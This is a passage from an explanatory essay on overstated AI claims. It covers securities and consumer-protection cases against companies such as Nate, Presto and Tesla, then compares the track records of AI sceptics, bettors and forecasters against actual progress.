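| Nate | Its app bought goods "without human intervention" | The automation rate was effectively zero | More than $40 million | Civil and criminal charges against the founder, 2025 |

The SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, under the law that governs advisers. The claims appeared on websites, on social media and in official filings (SEC, 2024). Delphia made its claims for about four years.

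Joonko said it used AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups, but the alleged lies were about its business, not its AI. According to the SEC (2024), the founder, Ilit Raz, invented testimonials and gave a suspicious investor forged contracts and bank statements. The agency's head of enforcement called the alleged scheme "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Prosecutors put the sum involved at $27 million, higher than the SEC's figure, in *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*.

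A company can mislead investors about a product that partly works. Presto sold Presto Voice, which took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes misleading claims about whose software the product used and how much human help it needed. From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit in use ran on another company's speech software, which Presto called "our technology". Presto then introduced its own software, which turned the customer's speech into text, but workers in countries such as the Philippines and India had to enter every order. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

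Presto told investors that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, by which it meant intervention by the restaurant's staff. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that investors didn't know the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Despite such messages, the SEC charged Presto under section 17(a)(2), for which it did not have to prove intent, and under rules on company reporting. The SEC (2025) explained that it imposed no fine because Presto had cooperated and corrected its filings. By then Presto had been delisted from Nasdaq. Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would run the business privately.

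The Nate case involves a claim almost identical to the first of the founder's three sentences. Albert Saniger started the company in about 2018 and told investors that its app could complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. Federal prosecutors in New York allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots", the simple scripts that rivals relied on, but in autumn 2021 he allegedly had his engineers build some for the holiday rush. The SEC's parallel complaint puts the money raised at more than $42 million (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025).

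Prosecutors must prove that Saniger knew his claims were false. They allege that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the number secret, which they will presumably offer as evidence that he knew. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), and a judge released him on a $250,000 bond. Each of the two criminal charges carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Quinn Emanuel reported in June 2026 that the court had scheduled a conference for 5 November, and that this was the first case over claims about AI to head for trial. A verdict would show how a jury treats a company that employed data scientists and hoped to automate its product later.

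Another chief executive, Paul Roberts, has already gone to prison. He ran Kubient, an advertising company that sold software called KAI for detecting fake views of adverts. The SEC alleged that Kubient told investors KAI had prevented about 300% more fraud than rival products, although the company had no data to support this. Roberts pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day. Prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud, so his conviction does little to show whether exaggerating what AI can do is a crime by itself.

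Using hidden human labour does not by itself break the law. In 2024 the press reported that about 1,000 workers in India checked nearly three quarters of the transactions in Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers take goods and leave without queuing to pay. Amazon called the reports erroneous (Hodge, 2026, *Criminally Overhyped*). Most AI systems need people to label data and handle difficult cases. A company gets into legal trouble when it tells investors that it has no such workers, or far fewer than it has.

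The SEC now brings fewer cases. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 456 enforcement actions in the financial year to September 2025, reportedly the lowest total in about 20 years. The agency started 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries that year, only four of them after its chairman, Gary Gensler, left in January. The agency says it is concentrating on outright fraud, and it still brings fraud cases involving AI. In May 2026 it accused a Texas man of raising about $12.3 million from some 150 people by promising them guaranteed profits from AI trading bots. It alleges that he spent at least $6.2 million of the money on himself.

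A company that makes exaggerated claims about a working product, as Presto did, may therefore have less to fear from the SEC than it did in 2024. Settling has also become less embarrassing, because in May 2026 the SEC dropped a 1972 policy that barred settling defendants from publicly denying the allegations.

### Operation AI Comply

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers rather than investors, and it doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choice. A company also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it.

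In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, Rytr and FBA Machine (Nextgov, *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative*, 2024). DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its documents were as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Three of the five cases involved promises of easy income, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The companies in those cases ran a familiar type of scheme, charging people for setting up online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable.

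Rytr sold a writing tool that could draft customer reviews, among other things. The FTC accused it of giving its users the means to deceive people, and Rytr accepted a ban on offering that service. In December 2025, after President Trump had ordered a review of rules that burden AI, the FTC cancelled the ban by a vote of two to none. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint never showed that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and that a tool with honest uses isn't illegal merely because somebody might misuse it.

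That was a smaller retreat from policing AI hype than it may seem, because nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. In the same document, the FTC cites the DoNotPay case as an example of proper enforcement and says it will keep pursuing companies that deceive customers about their AI. Fleischaker (2026) reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the agency started more than a dozen AI washing cases in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses. One concerned Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said tests had found it 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance.

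Large technology companies have mostly faced milder scrutiny, from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. It has questioned claims about AI by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, and Hodge reports that all four have been revising or withdrawing some of them. The faults it often finds, according to Fleischaker, include advertising features before their release, showing demonstrations that the product can't reliably match, and basing productivity figures on users' impressions rather than measurements. The division's decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and opposing lawyers can use them.

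### Tesla's promises in court

Tesla's investors, its customers and the state of California have all challenged what the company says about its cars, with different results because different rules apply. An early lawsuit concerned Elon Musk's 2017 statement that Tesla was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Tesla fell far short, and investors sued, alleging that staff had already told Musk the target was impossible. In 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Tesla. The court held that saying a company is "on track" only repeats its goal, which the law protects as a forecast. A company can still lose that protection by adding a concrete false claim about the present, such as that a production line is already running.

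Investors sued Musk and Tesla in February 2023, alleging that they had for years exaggerated how well and how safely the company's cars drove themselves. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed the complaint. She held that some statements were protected forecasts, and that for others the investors had not given enough reason to believe that they were false at the time or that Musk knew it. Musk's missed dates, many hedged with "probably" or "I think", were not enough to sustain the complaint.

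Another group of shareholders sued in August 2025, after videos of Tesla's new taxi service in Austin showed cars speeding and using the wrong lane. The shares had jumped when the service opened, but then fell about 6% in two days. This complaint alleges that Tesla knew the taxis might be dangerous and hid that risk when it promised a safe launch, and it relies less on missed dates.

Customers have done better, because they can point to something specific Tesla sold them. In 2018, Tesla set up a fund of more than $5 million to settle a lawsuit by buyers of an Autopilot upgrade, who complained that promised features had arrived late or worked badly. In another suit, Thomas LoSavio said he had paid $8,000 for self-driving software in 2017 because Tesla advertised that its cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves.

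Tesla replied that failing to reach a long-term goal isn't fraud. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that this might be true, but let the claims about the hardware and the promised drive across the country proceed. Whether a car's cameras and computer are good enough is a fact about the car already sold, even if nobody can be sure until the software exists. Musk strengthened the customers' case in January 2025, when he told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the software.

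In August 2025 Lin allowed LoSavio and others to sue on behalf of Californians who bought the package between October 2016 and July 2024. The group leaves out most buyers from May 2017 onwards, because Tesla's contracts sent disputes to private arbitration unless the customer had opted out. Lin decided only that the buyers' claims were similar enough to try together. Tesla could still win by showing that its hardware was adequate or that buyers did not rely on the claim.

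The strictest ruling came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers must stay alert, but the department argued that a warning can't make up for a name it contradicts. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found Tesla's use of both names misleading and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the department shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

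Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend sales. Tesla has gone to court to overturn the finding that it misled buyers.

A warning can therefore protect Musk when he forecasts a date to investors, but may not protect Tesla when it names a product it sells. The missed dates have done Tesla little harm in court. Its legal trouble has come from its claims about cars already on the road.

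### Do lawsuits and penalties change anything?

Private lawsuits probably worry companies more than the SEC's fines do. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) cites a Stanford Law School database that had recorded 53 AI-related class actions by investors by mid-2025. Sneider puts the median settlement at $11.5 million, about 50 times Delphia's penalty, and says filings were doubling each year. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that works with Stanford on the database, counted seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Filings therefore doubled in 2024, then grew by about 60% in 2025 if the second half matched the first. Fleischaker reports that investors filed several more in 2026.

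These numbers are counts of accusations, and they include cases in which a company allegedly hid how AI was damaging its business, which is nearly the opposite of AI washing. Judges dismiss many such suits, as Martínez-Olguín did, and companies often settle others to avoid the cost of a trial, so the number of suits and the size of settlements don't show how many claims were false.

The most relevant study of whether investors take the SEC's actions seriously used cryptocurrencies rather than shares. *The Cost of AI Washing* (Zhang and Damani, 2026) compared how the prices of digital tokens marketed as AI projects and those of similar tokens without the label moved after three SEC actions from 2024 and 2025. The SEC had accused none of these projects, but after the early actions the AI tokens fell significantly more than the others, which suggests that buyers had begun to doubt the label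 itself. The reaction had faded by the third action.

Zhang and Damani think investors learned quickly. Investors may have concluded that the SEC's cases would not reach the tokens, or they may already have valued the tokens lower because of the risk, so they learned nothing new from a third case. With only three events, it is hard to separate these explanations. Crypto traders are also a poor guide to how pension funds that own shares in large companies would react.

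### Europe and Britain

European law distinguishes boasts from factual claims in much the same way. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices allows ordinary advertising exaggeration that isn't meant to be taken literally, and lets authorities demand evidence for factual claims. In June 2025 France's consumer protection agency ordered Tesla to stop misleading customers about how far its cars could drive themselves. It gave the company four months to comply and threatened a fine of €50,000 a day if it didn't.

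Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without first going to court. The fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. For Tesla, whose revenue was about $98 billion in 2024, the maximum would be nearly $10 billion, although the regulator would be unlikely to impose that much.

Britain has also increased its protection for forecasts made to investors. Since January 2026, if a company labels a statement in its prospectus (the document describing shares offered for sale) as forward-looking, investors can claim compensation for it only if the people responsible knew it was untrue or misleading, or were reckless about whether it was. Unlike the American protection, the British one covers a company's first sale of shares to the public. An AI company listing in London could therefore forecast human-level AI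 in its prospectus with protection it would not have in New York.

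## Have the sceptics forecast any better?

A company that exaggerates may have to answer to a regulator or a judge, but a commentator who wrongly predicts that the AI industry is about to collapse risks only their reputation, and only if somebody checks. Some critics have made forecasts as definite as Elon Musk's, so people can judge those forecasts the same way.

### Ed Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron runs a small public relations firm, hosts a podcast and writes a newsletter in which he argues that AI is a financial bubble built on products of little use. The programmer Dan Luu graded his forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything". Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped items that he thought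 ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could prove wrong, or that were bound to come true.

Luu works through one example in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", citing an outside estimate that Facebook was losing monthly users. He also said that big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Meta's results since then look like this:

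| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $135 billion | 16% | $47 billion |
| 2024 | $165 billion | 22% | $69 billion |
| 2025 | $201 billion | 22% | $83 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $117 billion | 30% | $42 billion |

In the first half of 2026, revenue also grew by 23% at Google's parent company and by 18% at Microsoft. Zitron's explanation for why companies were turning to AI in 2024 was that they had run out of ways to grow, but companies growing this fast had not. His prediction that Meta would die could still come true, because he gave no date. The weakest figure is Meta's profit, which rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026. That may support a different worry, that AI costs too much.

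Several of Zitron's other wrong predictions gave a number or a date. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes some of them from Luu's review.

- He said that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, was dying and could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion.
- Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". Five months after that deadline, Anthropic held the largest flotation on record.
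- He called Google's target of 500 million users for Gemini so unrealistic that its head, Sundar Pichai, should lose his job over it. Gemini had 750 million by the end of 2025.
- In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". By METR's estimates, the length of software task that OpenAI's best model could handle had grown by about half between April and August 2025 alone.

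Luu considers Zitron's reasoning a bigger problem than the failed predictions, but he also criticises how certain Zitron sounds. He reads some of Zitron's statements as implying at least 99.9999% confidence, which would mean expecting to be wrong at most about once in a million tries. The figure is Luu's guess, because Zitron used insults rather than probabilities. But readers take such language as certainty, and Zitron gave no other indication of how sure he was.

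Luu alone chose and graded all these items, and he plainly dislikes Zitron's work. Nobody knows which predictions ChatGPT left out. Luu expects that his review contains several errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably been writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. The score also depends on which predictions Luu excluded. For example, a Reddit user had listed as wrong Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu excluded the prediction because a company that loses money must do one or the other. A more generous grader would have counted it as correct.

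There are still reasons to trust the broad result. Meta's revenue and Cursor's sale price do not depend on Luu's opinion. He has also graded optimists harshly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is often credited with 86% accuracy, but Luu found he was right about 7% of the time on the same predictions. Luu does not mark everyone down, since he gave the programmer Steve Yegge good marks.

Zitron (2026) gave a kind of reply in *Premium* in November, complaining that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point about prices, since an investor can be right that shares cost too much and wrong about when they will fall. Musk's admirers defend his dates for self-driving cars in the same way. But the defence fails for a forecast with a deadline, and it doesn't apply to the claim that models had stopped improving, which was about the present.

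The blogger Nick Heer (2026) reports in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* that Vanity Fair asked Zitron a single question about his wrong predictions, and that Zitron replied that he had learned a lot in two years. Luu quotes Zitron as writing that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and finds that he made fewer dated forecasts afterwards.

Some of what Zitron fears could still happen. Nobody knows whether the labs' revenue will grow enough to pay for the computing power they have ordered. A crash would prove him right about the finances, but as Luu notes, companies can go bankrupt while the models they built keep changing how people work.

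### Gary Marcus's record

Gary Marcus has done better, mostly by disputing other people's dates. When Musk forecast in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not respond, and he would have lost. In early 2026 Marcus wrote that Tesla would not have a million robotaxis that year, and in December it had about 1,300. He was right that GPT-5 was a modest improvement over the models just before it, but it was more than a modest improvement over GPT-4.

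These were fairly safe calls, because someone who says that a dramatic event won't happen by next year is usually right. It is harder to notice when a dramatic forecast is about to come true, and here Marcus has done worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's coming progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

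Marcus described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that Claude could not have found it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, so it doesn't show that AGI has arrived. Alpöge's account partly supports him. Alpöge guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Marcus is right that a proof is not AGI, but his point about guidance applies less to the hundreds of problems on which OpenAI reported progress in October, because nobody could have coached its model through each one.

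### What a bet adds to a forecast

To make a bet, two people have to agree on a deadline, what counts as success and who decides. That removes most of the excuses forecasters use later. The odds also show roughly how likely each side thinks the event is, and the loser pays.

The best-known bet on AI progress is the one Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. Four are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game. Two need an expert, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-level book, writing an Oscar-level screenplay, making a Nobel-level discovery, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

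Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus if judges accepted by both men decide that AI can do at least eight of the tasks in the bet by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (0.91 × $2,000 ≈ 0.09 × $20,000). In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

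Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". The bet's test is looser, because a task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Claude wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, so AI may be able to convert other proofs, although it has to succeed on all 20 papers. Even if AI did that and all six easier tasks, Brundage would have seven and would still need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery made with little or no human help.

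Other people have bet on the economic effects of AI. The table shows how likely the event would have to be for each bet to be fair to both sides.

| Event | Stakes for and against | Fair chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do eight of Marcus's ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 and $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | $5,000 and $25,000 | 17% | Crash side has all but lost |
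| American output per person grows by 15% in one year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 and $240,000 | 20% | Open |

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agreed that a crash meant meeting at least two of three revenue conditions. Two of the conditions were annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI and below $400 million at Anthropic. Both companies take in many times those amounts, so Remmelt, who expected the crash, can no longer win.

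In the third bet, from August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet on fast growth against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). American output per person normally grows by about 2% a year. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

Bets are imperfect evidence. Marcus and Brundage will each donate the same amount whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They also ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. People may accept bad odds for the publicity, too. Refusing a bet is even weaker evidence. Musk ignored two $1 million bets offered by Marcus, the second over Musk's forecast for 2027, but he had little reason to accept, since the sum is trivial to him and a loss would make headlines.

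### Cautious forecasters who were too slow

Some of the largest errors about AI came from careful people who were neither selling it nor calling it a bubble. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity and also forecast nearer events. The table includes one of those nearer forecasts. The two test-score forecasts come from Todd, who writes about AGI and joined a later panel run by the same institute in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further from the actual results.

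| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
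| Solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI Forecast Ledger records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model each scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad. The superforecasters' squared error on that question was about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Events that calibrated forecasters put at 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone proves little. But the same superforecasters had given only 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached on three other tests by mid-2025, and four misses in the same direction look like a shared mistake.

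The proof of the Riemann hypothesis beat expectations by the widest margin. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave forecasts for problems of that kind that were about 28 years too late. According to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 a week before it appeared, even though AI had solved hundreds of open problems in October 2026.

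Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also misread low scores. When a model's score rises from 2% to 4%, people tend to expect 6% next, but steady progress at that stage means doubling, to 8% and then 16%.

Todd concludes that AI company leaders were the only group who were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. By his reckoning, someone who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well. That works for Amodei's forecast about code but not for Musk's about cars, which ran many years late. Todd had also taken a side himself, arguing in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite likely, and most of his examples come from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on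 output or employment by now, and there has been none.

A well-known optimistic forecast, *AI 2027*, also ran ahead of events. The scenario, published in 2025, describes AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of its predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

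Some sceptics change their minds. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test to measure reasoning that language models lacked. When an OpenAI model scored 75.7% on it in late 2024, he wrote, "I need to switch my worldview about what AI can do", according to *Beyond the AI hype*, a response to common doubts about AI from the think-tank CFG.

### What commentators gain from certainty

Someone whose income depends on an opinion stands to lose money by changing it. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that the surest way to build a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". A provocative view attracts attention, which encourages the writer to take a more provocative one, until the view becomes their personal brand. Forecasters face the same incentive, since sounding surer than a rival wins the audience.

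Zitron's newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers when Wired profiled him, and his podcast was among Spotify's 20 most popular technology shows, according to the extract that Tsai reprints. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) tells readers that a paid subscription costs $70 a year and usually brings between 10,000 and 18,000 words a week. If one subscriber in 20 paid, he would receive $280,000 a year in subscriptions. Most paying readers presumably subscribe because they agree with him, so he could lose money by admitting that the models had improved, much as a founder could lose an investor by making a modest forecast. This incentive doesn't show that he is insincere.

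Journalists reward both sceptics and enthusiasts with coverage. Heer complains that the press keeps casting Zitron as the AI sceptic when more sober and better qualified critics are available. Marcus complains that editors repeat executives' promises without checking their records because the story that "everything is about to change" gets clicks. Todd, who thinks AI was underestimated, also asks readers to subscribe to his newsletter.

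Commentators can attract a large audience without sounding certain. Luu guesses that Simon Willison, whose style is the opposite of clickbait, has a larger audience among programmers than Zitron does. But programmers use AI systems every day and can check what Willison tells them. Luu thinks Zitron also reaches a wider public that an accurate description of AI would never attract.
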